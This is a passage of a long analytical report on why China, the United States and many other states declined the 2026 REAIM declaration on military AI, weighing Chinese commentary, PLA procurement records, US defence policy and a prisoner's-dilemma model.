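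The charge that summit rules serve the countries leading in AI also fits the 2026 declaration less well than the earlier documents. The United States, which Zhu and Su chiefly had in mind, did not endorse it either, while Pakistan, Kenya and Ghana did. The emphasis on responsible behaviour also has support within the UN. Zhu and Su report that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, told the Hague summit that this approach to arms control was necessary.

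China has also made proposals outside the UN. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers military uses among others, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. China can fairly reply that it was offering ideas, not asking states to sign up to rules, but the hosts of REAIM could say much the same about a document that only invites states to follow its recommendations.

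### What a party newspaper and Chinese scholars say

The most direct Chinese explanation of the 2026 decision is still Jin Liang's commentary in *Beijing Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. The paper's editors are unlikely to print an explanation that would embarrass the authorities, but Jin may not have spoken to the delegation or seen its instructions.

In Geopolitechs' English summary, Jin argues that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use" and about the lack of a mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology early. He thinks the framework could entrench Western technological dominance and limit the autonomy of developing countries, and that certain provisions may carry an ideological bias. He writes that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to research, develop and deploy it without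 "unreasonable rules".

He then describes two obstacles that affected both China and the United States. Military AI involves secret capabilities, so nobody can easily check whether a country is keeping its promises. Each government may prefer that everyone show restraint, but neither holds back because each fears that its rival will cheat. The technology also changes faster than the rules, and a declaration mostly of principles does little about specific dangers such as autonomous weapons or battlefield errors. He thinks both countries therefore saw little value in signing.

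Some of these reasons conflict. If the declaration is too vague to have practical force, it can hardly take away the room that China needs to develop weapons. Jin could answer that vague words are risky because rivals can interpret them later, which is a reasonable worry about a term like "responsible". But China's own principles are at least as vague and include no verification system. Geopolitechs' summary does not identify the provisions that Jin considers biased, so readers cannot check that charge against the declaration.

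He criticises Washington for avoiding rules that might limit its freedom to deploy military AI, then offers China's need for the same freedom as a justification. He would presumably say that the country behind has a better claim to that freedom than the country ahead. That position is coherent and follows from the principle that the strongest should show the most restraint. But it is still an argument for fewer limits on China, and a diplomat would be unlikely to put it so openly.

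The scholars in the Tsinghua collection of June 2026 are more conciliatory, and none explains why China did not sign in A Coruña. Xiao Qian, who had spoken on a panel at the summit, fears that AI governance could become "absorbed entirely into geopolitical confrontation". She also worries that a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. She recommends confidence-building measures on military AI and better channels for reporting AI incidents, both of which are also themes of the declaration.

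Qi goes further and considers China's positions "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit" with the American principles of responsible AI, which is hard to reconcile with Jin's talk of ideological bias. He wants the two countries to support rules through the UN, the five permanent members of the Security Council or "other effective platforms", so he would accept venues other than the UN. He also proposes a narrow crisis channel for when an AI system behaves strangely. The two sides would exchange a few facts, such as the time, the area affected and any signs of tampering, and leave the question of blame for later.

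His colleague Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, is more cautious about military matters. He advises the two governments to build on principles they already share before attempting detailed military talks, and to take their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to the UN. These essays suggest that Chinese experts agree with much of the substance of documents like the A Coruña declaration. But they are academics whose centre does research for Chinese ministries, and their views are not a guide to what the delegation was told to do.

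### The endorsement of 2023

The main difficulty for China's case is that it endorsed the Call to Action, which also came from a summit outside the UN. China already preferred universal rules before that endorsement, having called for a "universal international regime" in its 2021 position paper.

One reply is that the UN has since become an alternative to REAIM. In February 2023 it had a forum for autonomous weapons but none for military AI as a whole, so a government that wanted to discuss the wider subject had good reason to support REAIM. The General Assembly took up military AI in late 2024 with resolution 79/239. China submitted its views the following April, and by the time of the A Coruña summit the first UN exchanges were only four months away. A second set of recommendations could then look like a distraction from the UN's work. This helps explain China's refusal in 2026 but not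 its refusal of the Seoul document in September 2024, before the Assembly had adopted the resolution. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN process, so it is hard to present REAIM and the UN as rivals.

China may also have refused to sign out of disappointment. During the Hague summit, a senior American defence official told the news site Defense One that neither China nor Russia had publicly described procedures to make sure its military AI was safe. Zhu and Su cite the remark as evidence that Washington was using the language of responsibility to stigmatise China. If officials in Beijing saw it the same way, they may have concluded that endorsing such documents earned them no credit. However, Zhu and Su wrote their essay too early to show this, and they criticise Western soft rules without mentioning that their own government had just endorsed one.

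The best reply is that China distinguishes between discussing military AI and making rules for it. China can welcome "inclusive platforms for discussion", as it did in its 2025 submission, and still insist that rules come from the UN. On this view, China endorsed the Call to Action because it was mostly an agreement to keep talking, and refused the later documents because they moved towards standards of conduct. This would also explain why China kept attending the summits. It means that China cannot be objecting only to where a document comes from, since it accepted one from the same kind of summit that asked for less. The reply is an inference from China's general statements, and it would be stronger if a Chinese official had named a recommendation in the 2026 declaration that only the UN should make.

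## The case that China is keeping its military options open

China has been willing to discuss military AI since 2023 but reluctant to accept standards of conduct for it. Sceptics think this is because China's armed forces want to use the technology and its leaders do not want outsiders asking how. On this reading, Beijing earns diplomatic credit by supporting principles, such as human control, that are too general to restrict it, and declines documents that could expose or slow its military programmes.

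### How the sceptics argue

Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this argument five years before the first REAIM summit. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) began with two announcements from 13 April 2018. At the CCW talks in Geneva, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use, so states could still develop and build them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons.

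Kania uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean that a government leaves its legal position unclear so that it can side with campaigners for a ban while its engineers keep working on the weapons. The way a government defines these weapons can help keep its position unclear. Days before the announcement, China had described autonomous weapons so narrowly that a system with an off switch would not count as one. The Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania inferred that the diplomats and the armed forces might not be talking about the same thing.

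She also raised a second motive as a possibility worth considering. Chinese military thinkers treat international law partly as a contest, which they call legal warfare, and one of its aims is to restrict an opponent through law. Public campaigns against "killer robots" put more pressure on democratic governments, which have to answer to voters, than on Beijing. Kania saw a precedent in cyber security, where China condemned American "hegemonism" while it built up its own offensive forces. But she acknowledged that China had sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

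Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued in 2022 that China's armed forces did not want to discuss military AI with their American counterparts. He made the argument in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. If he was right, the reassuring speeches came from a ministry that neither builds nor uses the weapons.

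Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute described this division at a workshop in Singapore on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the A Coruña summit. According to *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), she said that the foreign ministry wants China to look like a responsible major power, while the defence ministry is reluctant to discuss arms control for military AI. China at first supported binding rules, but as its rivalry with the United States intensified, it began to worry that they would hold back its own military AI. It now prefers non-binding or flexible arrangements.

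Zhang's version is more persuasive than Kania's in one respect, because it does not assume a coordinated plan to deceive. Chinese diplomats could believe what they say about human control and still lack the authority to sign anything that affects the armed forces. That would fit what happened at the summit, where a foreign ministry official set out principles and his government then declined to sign the declaration. But Seow's account of Zhang's remarks does not mention the defence ministry intervening over the declaration, and that ministry's spokespeople have used the same language about human control as the diplomats.

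Jin Liang's call in Beijing Daily for room to develop military AI also supports the sceptics' case, because it is close to what Kania and Zhang suspect. Jin was defending the refusal to sign, so he had no reason to invent an unflattering motive.

The A Coruña declaration is non-binding and flexible, so a government with the preferences Zhang describes should have found it easy to endorse. A sceptic can answer that endorsing it would still have exposed China to more political pressure than a general promise of human control would. Suppose a Chinese unit buys software that directs a group of armed drones. Had China endorsed the declaration, which recommends legal reviews, testing and audit trails, another government could ask at the next summit who reviewed the software and who can stop the drones. China could refuse to answer, but it would look evasive.

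Signing would still expose China to only mild questioning about its forces, since the declaration lets each state judge what it can reveal. The sceptical reading therefore assumes that Chinese leaders want to avoid even that. This is believable for a military as secretive as China's, but no document confirms it.

The argument can also be made to fit any decision China makes, since endorsing a document can be read as gaining credit while giving up little, and declining one as protecting its options. The argument is worth testing only if it predicts which documents China will decline, namely those that would expose or delay something its military is actually doing.

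### Intelligentization

Chinese planners describe the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in three stages. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) explained these stages to a commission that advises the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment. Informatization means connecting that equipment to networks such as satellite navigation. Intelligentization means adding AI and other new technologies to the connected force. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up all three together by 2027, rather than one after another.

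A mechanized coastal missile battery, for example, has a modern launcher, and an informatized one also receives ships' positions from radar and satellites. In an intelligentized force, software would compare those feeds, pick out a warship among merchant vessels and recommend which battery should fire. An officer might still give the order, but would depend on the software for nearly all information about the target.

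The plan follows from how Chinese strategists expect to fight the United States. They want to break the links that let American forces work together, including satellites, communications and supply systems, and do not think they must destroy those forces ship by ship. In a conflict the weak points would keep shifting, and Stokes argues that only computers could process the information fast enough to find them.

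Intelligentization is therefore a plan for the whole force, so China could not trade it away as it might a single type of missile. The A Coruña declaration covers military AI in general and so applies to nearly all of the plan, whereas a ban on one class of weapon could leave most of it unaffected. This gives the sceptics a better reason than secrecy alone for Beijing to be wary of REAIM.

China has been open about wanting military AI. Li Chijiang declared the ambition in A Coruña, and five months later Xi Jinping called at a Politburo study session for wider military use of AI and autonomous control technology, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The sceptics' complaint is that China will not describe the limits it would observe in using military AI.

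### From the parade ground to the purchase order

Public evidence of AI-enabled weapons in Chinese service is thin. In February 2024 Stokes judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy enabled by AI. He thought the PLA probably already used basic AI to sort intelligence, and he cited an April 2023 news report of a test in which AI helped to aim artillery. His judgement is nearly three years old, a long time in this field, and software is hard to detect because it doesn't show up in satellite images.

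Training offers somewhat more recent evidence. At the Singapore workshop, Yang Zi of RSIS said that the PLA had held experimental training with drone swarms and was increasingly using drones in joint exercises. He mentioned finding targets and jamming electronics as possible roles. Seow's report does not include how many drones took part or whether a person approved each action, so the "swarms" could have been anything from drones flying preset paths to drones dividing targets among themselves.

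China's military parade in Beijing in September 2025 focused on unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators cannot tell from a parade how much these systems do without an operator. Stokes makes the same point about drones in general, since an aircraft with no crew on board may still have a remote pilot.

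China will show more military technology at the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December 2026. AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) cites analysts who think the event is more about strategic signalling than sales. One exhibit, the Hongshan system from a subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, bears directly on human control. It connects drones, ground vehicles and boats in one network. In *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, the Global Times reporter Liang (2026) describes the system as taking them from reconnaissance through simulation to "AI-generated strike plans" and an assessment of the results.

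The company plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that the machines there need to make some decisions autonomously to make up for satellite delays. Promises of human control are difficult in practice because letting a weapon decide for itself becomes more useful the further it is from its commander and the worse the connection. The company also advertises "effective control and traceability", so a buyer could presumably keep a person in charge. However, Hongshan is a manufacturer's exhibit, and Liang does not report that any Chinese unit uses it.

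Purchasing records are the most detailed evidence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In each request, a unit describes what it wants and asks companies to bid. The researchers collected the requests from public Chinese sources, using keyword searches and a language model to find the relevant ones. The model also translated them, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

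They found requests for AI in every domain of warfare, including space and cyberspace. Many were for decision-support software, which gathers information and proposes options to an officer. One unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to recognise submarines by sound or to help missiles tell targets from background clutter. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage after a strike. Most of the targeting requests dealt with the first three steps (finding, fixing and tracking), and a few with the last.

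Most of this work does not involve a machine choosing whom to kill, but it still affects human control because an officer who approves a strike relies on what the software found. REAIM covers this kind of AI, but talks about autonomous weapons largely leave it out.

The study is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and they left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers. They did not count requests by type of task, so readers cannot tell what share concerns targeting. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the bids produced anything that worked. They also withheld references to the individual documents, which are no longer online, so other scholars cannot easily check the translations.

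Contract awards are a step closer to use than requests. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. CSET counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, of which 338 won two or more. Most won only one, as one would expect from a military trying out many suppliers. An award does not show that soldiers received a working system.

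Later documents concern newer AI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a request for a command system, running on a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. McFaul and Bresnick wrote in April 2026 to persuade Congress to tighten export controls, so they had a reason to pick striking examples. They too admit that public documents do not support broad claims about what the PLA has adopted.

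The record supports part of the sceptical case. Chinese military units were seeking AI that could find targets and coordinate unmanned vehicles while Chinese diplomats were calling for restraint, and projects with three-month deadlines leave little time for elaborate review. But there is much stronger evidence of what the PLA wants than of the capabilities it already has.

### Commanders and machines in Chinese military writing

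Military authors are bolder than the procurement officers. In an issue of China Military Science published in the summer of 2026, a major general who heads a PLA engineering university wrote that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA. In the same journal, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology more cautiously proposed that people and machines decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and form their own plans.

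Articles like these are arguments about future policy, and a general can publish an idea that the forces never adopt. PLA Daily, the military newspaper, is a better guide to the official line because nothing appears in it without authorization. Its theory article *浅析AI赋能机理* (November 2026), roughly "a brief analysis of how AI adds to combat power", treats the study of AI as key to gaining an advantage in battle.

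The newspaper has also insisted for years that machines must not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, for combinations of Chinese terms. He counted the articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. These grew 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles about AI grew 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513. Lim treats the result as evidence of what the institution is committed to saying, not of what officers privately believe.

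The armed forces now mention human control to their own soldiers, in Chinese, three times as often as before. They would have little reason to do so if it were only a message for foreign diplomats, which weakens a simple version of the sceptical argument. Kania herself thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, partly because the technology was unreliable and partly because a highly centralised force that hesitates to give its officers much freedom would not readily give it to machines.

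Lim thinks the line is under strain. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only one of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim reads both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's lack of full trust in his commanders. Probasco and colleagues similarly report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weak officers. Leaders who doubt their officers might keep a person formally in charge but expect that person to follow the machine's advice.

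Chinese writers also disagree that the forces are ready. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers feared that China was behind the United States in developing and fielding AI, and they described obstacles to catching up. These worries can support either side, because doubts about whether a system works are a reason to test it for longer, while fear of falling behind is a reason to avoid any commitment that takes time.

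"Control" can also mean two things. The Communist Party wants weapons that never act against its orders, while international humanitarian law requires weapons that commanders can direct at soldiers and away from civilians. A weapon could meet the first requirement without meeting the second. The PLA's evident concern with command makes China's statements about human control more credible, but it is weaker evidence of how its forces would protect civilians.

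### What each military publishes about its own rules

The United States publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, so critics can see what it does and does not prohibit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions and sets guidelines to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and deployed unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Breaking Defense reported when the directive came out that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

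The January 2023 version of that policy was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American legislators. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, called the order a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about how to update the definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text therefore shows what Washington was willing to publish then, but may no longer describe the rules American forces must follow.

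The rules the PLA itself follows are harder to establish. Chinese officials recommend testing and human control to all states, but in the statements quoted here they cite no published Chinese regulation. Stokes found that China discloses little about its military modernization, including AI. The PLA may still have rules on autonomy, since armies keep many regulations secret.

China is a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), and Article 36 of that treaty requires it to determine whether a new weapon would violate international law. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, so China's formal obligation is stricter. But Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how China would assess a system like Hongshan.

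Some of the sceptics' best evidence is that China, unlike the United States, has not published a procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons. The United States did so in 2012 and again in 2023 without revealing how any weapon works. China's calls for human control would be more credible if it did the same. However, a published procedure does not necessarily restrain a military, and the American directive is a weak limit on American forces because the Pentagon can rewrite it in 90 days.

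### Why the programmes do not explain the refusal by themselves

Other countries are building these systems too. Probasco and colleagues list the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta as examples of decision-support software. InternetUA notes that the United States used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on its timetable in the first week of December.

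Chinese officials could fairly ask why their programmes count as evidence of bad faith when American ones do not. A sceptic would reply that because China urges restraint on others, its purchases should be compared with its words. That is a reasonable test of hypocrisy, but it does not show why China made a particular decision.

Countries can sign and still have military AI programmes. A session at the Singapore workshop covered the adoption of military AI in South Korea and Japan, and both countries endorsed the A Coruña declaration. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents while it was developing military AI. Those governments evidently thought they could accept the recommendations and continue their programmes. If China thought otherwise, the reason must be how much disclosure it can tolerate, how it regards the other signatories, or what it expects from an arms race with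 the United States.

The dates raise a further problem for the sceptics. The PLA's goal of faster intelligentization dates from 2020, and the requests that CSET collected begin in January 2023, the month before China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, the only REAIM document it has signed. Chinese units were already seeking military AI at that point, so their interest in the technology cannot by itself explain the later refusals. Zhang attributes the change to the worsening rivalry with Washington. A sceptic could also argue that the later documents asked for more.

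## The case that the summits lost support for reasons not special to China

China was one of about 50 governments, out of the 85 present, that had not endorsed the declaration when the A Coruña summit closed. Chinese doctrine and diplomacy do not explain why the others stayed out. The third reading of China's conduct is therefore based on the summit itself and the politics of early 2026. The United States had turned against agreements of this kind, its allies were nervous, and the hosts wanted a more practical text.

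### Attendance held up, endorsement did not

Governments remained interested in military AI governance and kept attending the summits, but far fewer signed the declaration in 2026.

| Summit | Countries attending | Endorsers at the close | Share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | about 80 | 60 | about 75% | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | 64% | endorsed | declined |
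| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 | 41% | declined | declined |

The Hague figures come from Courthouse News, which counted twenty attending countries that had not signed by the end of the summit. For Seoul, the attendance comes from NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military* and the number of endorsers from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Ermert's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for the German technology site heise, put attendance in A Coruña at 80 states, which would raise the share that signed there to 44 percent.

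Ten more states, not including China, endorsed the 2026 declaration after the summit, so some of the states that had not endorsed it on 5 February were delaying rather than refusing. The total is still 16 below Seoul's, so at least 16 governments, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul Blueprint but have not endorsed its successor.

A U.S. State Department (2023) statement lists Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia as supporters of Washington's own non-binding declaration on military AI, so they evidently had no objection in principle to a text of this type. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists none of the five as endorsers of the REAIM 2026 declaration. North Macedonia attended the summit, but the other four may not have.

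Some large states have never joined. India declined to sign in 2026, according to Vision IAS's *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails* (2026), as it had in Seoul. A news story reposted on WebJosh says India, Brazil and South Africa did not sign in The Hague, and Brazil and South Africa are also missing from Spain's list of signatories.

India may have a legal reason for not signing. In November 2025 it voted for the UN resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), published by its Permanent Mission to the UN, records that India does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. The first recommendation in paragraph 8 of *Pathways to Action* is to comply with applicable international law, including human rights law. India has not publicly connected the two. Still, a single clause can be enough to keep a government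 from signing, for reasons unrelated to China or the United States.

Pakistan's endorsement of the declaration is a reason to doubt that China lobbied against it. Pakistan is one of China's closest military partners and would have been an obvious government to approach if Beijing had seen the declaration as a threat. No account of such lobbying has come to light.

### Washington changes course

Until 2025 the United States promoted documents like these. At the Hague summit, alongside the Call to Action, it launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which set out ten measures of responsible behaviour and asked other states to endorse them. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had done so, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The law firm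 Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) describes a meeting in the United States in March 2024, where 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups. By October 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration, DefenseScoop (2024) reported.

Vestner and Cleobury write in Just Security that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. They cite no announcement, so Washington may have let the meetings lapse. The Blueprint mentions the Political Declaration, but the 2026 text does not.

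On 9 January 2026, less than four weeks before the A Coruña summit, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), sent senior officials a new AI strategy. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The forces are to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and officials must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

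The strategy discusses "responsible AI" under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism". It bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" and requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier cannot forbid a lawful military application. Hegseth ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy and did not abolish it, so Defense One (2026) slightly overstated the change when it counted responsible AI among the blockers that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

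An administration that had just told its forces to treat procedures as obstacles would have looked inconsistent endorsing a list of procedures a month later, even though it could test its systems thoroughly and still move fast. The Reuters report from the summit quotes no American official on the refusal, so this connection is an inference, though a reasonable one. It fits other American policy at the time. Washington had voted against the UN resolution on military AI in October, and its new National Defense Strategy dismissed the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Vestner and Cleobury predicted before the summit that the United States would not drive the discussions, and the small size of the American delegation is consistent with that.

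Jin Liang, the *Beijing Daily* reporter, explains American motives differently. According to Geopolitechs' summary, he argues that Washington wants to protect its lead and prefers to write rules in a "small circle" of allies. The January strategy supports the first claim. The second describes the Political Declaration fairly well, but by February 2026 Washington had dropped that project and was refusing to join a text that most of its Western European allies had endorsed.

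American policy has continued to change since February, so the January strategy is better evidence of Washington's views then than now. The June memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also required the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and it replaced Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2024, according to Fudan University. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* nevertheless reports that the administration is growing more cautious, partly because of the dispute with Anthropic.

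### Nervous allies and a more practical text

Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The report, which ThePrint carried, does not name the countries. RSIS researchers point to fears that the United States might annex Greenland and to older disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies.

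The reasoning was presumably that a government that depends on American protection gains little from endorsing a non-binding document and might annoy Washington by doing so. The list of endorsers only partly supports this. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all on NATO's eastern edge, are absent. But Finland, Norway and Romania endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine, which needs American goodwill more than any of them, and Denmark, which has the most at stake in Greenland.

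RSIS also blames the summit's delay. The hosts had planned to hold it in the second half of 2025, and the researchers think governments lost momentum while they waited. On the original schedule, delegates would have met before Hegseth issued his strategy and before the worst of the Greenland dispute.

The strain in the alliance and the need for American protection can explain why few countries signed, but they do not explain China's refusal, because neither applies to China.

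Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This could apply to China, but she did not say which governments or policies she meant. Her view deserves some weight because the institute has advised all three summit hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain (UNIDIR, 2026). The move towards practice was also deliberate. *Artificial Urgency* (Just Security, 2026) quotes the summit's aim as "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to turn agreed principles into measures.

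### The prisoner's dilemma

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries press on. That explanation applies to allies and rivals alike. Jin used the same phrase about China and the United States.

The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, two rival states, A and B, can each either restrain their military AI or race ahead. The table ranks the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

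| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B shows restraint, state A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing, because racing gives it a lead. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint, because it falls behind, and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Promises don't solve the problem, because each state gains by breaking its own. The states need some way to check on each other and penalize cheating.

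The game is a reasonable sketch of why armed forces adopt AI faster than their governments might like, but it is a poor account of who signed in A Coruña. The declaration there is not binding, so a state could sign it and keep racing to adopt AI. A state that hoped to exploit its rivals' restraint should even have been keen to sign, to encourage that restraint. The game therefore predicts many signatures and little restraint, but few states signed.

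Ukraine endorsed the declaration while at war with Russia, which did not. If endorsing meant restraint, Ukraine chose the worst option, limiting itself while its enemy did not. It is much more likely that its government did not think it was giving anything up. The Dutch seem to have seen it the same way. The Netherlands endorsed the text, but its defence ministry's chief information officer, Jeroen van der Vlugt, argued at the summit that the rule requiring a human to trigger each weapon is outdated, as Ermert reports.

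The rankings in the table are doubtful too. Many of the recommendations help the state that follows them, whatever its rivals do. An army that tests its targeting software and protects its data from tampering gets weapons that are less likely to hit its own troops. At the other extreme, a government confident of winning may prefer an open race to mutual restraint. Its 3 and 2 in the table would then be swapped, and it would no longer face a dilemma, because racing would not leave it worse off than mutual restraint. Hegseth's strategy, with its stated aim of "Military AI Dominance", is closer to this than to the position Brekelmans described. Better verification would not persuade such a government to agree to restraint.

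A weaker version of the minister's point still holds if endorsement has real but modest drawbacks, such as slower procurement or awkward questions at the next summit. A government might then refuse to endorse while its main rival avoids those drawbacks.

### What the American absence changed for Beijing

The American refusal may have made it easier for China to refuse. China stood out in Seoul, where DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) was typical of the headlines. The headlines from A Coruña named both China and the United States, and a critic of Beijing had to criticise Washington as well.

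The United States' absence from the declaration may also have removed a reason for China to endorse it. The United States would be China's most valuable partner in the declaration's confidence-building measures. Without US participation, China would have been offering information to Europeans and South Koreans while getting none from the rival it worries about most.

No Chinese official has given either reason, and China also had an incentive to sign, because endorsing a text that Washington had rejected would have let it present itself as the responsible power. It had done so a year earlier. In February 2025, more than 60 countries, including China, endorsed the Paris AI summit's statement, which the United States and Britain refused to endorse, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That statement was about "inclusive and sustainable"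 AI, not military AI, so Beijing gave up less by endorsing it.

American enthusiasm did not bring China in either. When 45 countries joined the Political Declaration in November 2023, China was "notably absent", as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. China joined alongside the United States in The Hague and without it in Paris. It stayed out in Seoul, where the United States joined, and in A Coruña, where the United States also stayed out. On that record, American participation is a bad predictor of Chinese participation. Washington's absence most likely made it easier for Beijing to refuse, which it would have done anyway, though this is an inference.

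China's refusal at Seoul is the main difficulty for this reading. It refused when American support was strong and 61 states endorsed, long before the Greenland dispute or Hegseth's strategy. The events of early 2026 may explain very well why endorsements fell from 61 to 35, but China was not one of the 61, so it did not contribute to that fall.

Refusal was common in Seoul too, which supports this reading by making China's choice look less unusual. But China had endorsed the Call to Action nineteen months earlier. Between the two summits, the United States kept its support and the total number of endorsements stayed about the same, so whatever changed Beijing's mind did not have the same effect on governments in general.

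## Whether the 2026 text asked more of China than the text it endorsed in 2023

The wording of the REAIM documents also changed between the Hague and Seoul summits. If the later documents committed endorsers to more than the Call to Action had, China could have signed the first and declined the next two without changing its policy.

States that endorsed the 2026 declaration accepted a good deal more than China did in 2023. But most of the additions are measures a military carries out internally, and those that would let outsiders see what it is doing are optional.

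### The three documents side by side

The table compares the Call to Action, as the Government of the Netherlands published it, with REAIM's Blueprint for Action and the *Pathways to Action* text from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs.

| | Call to Action, 2023 (China endorsed) | Blueprint for Action, 2024 (China declined) | Pathways to Action, 2026 (China declined) |
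|---|---|---|---|
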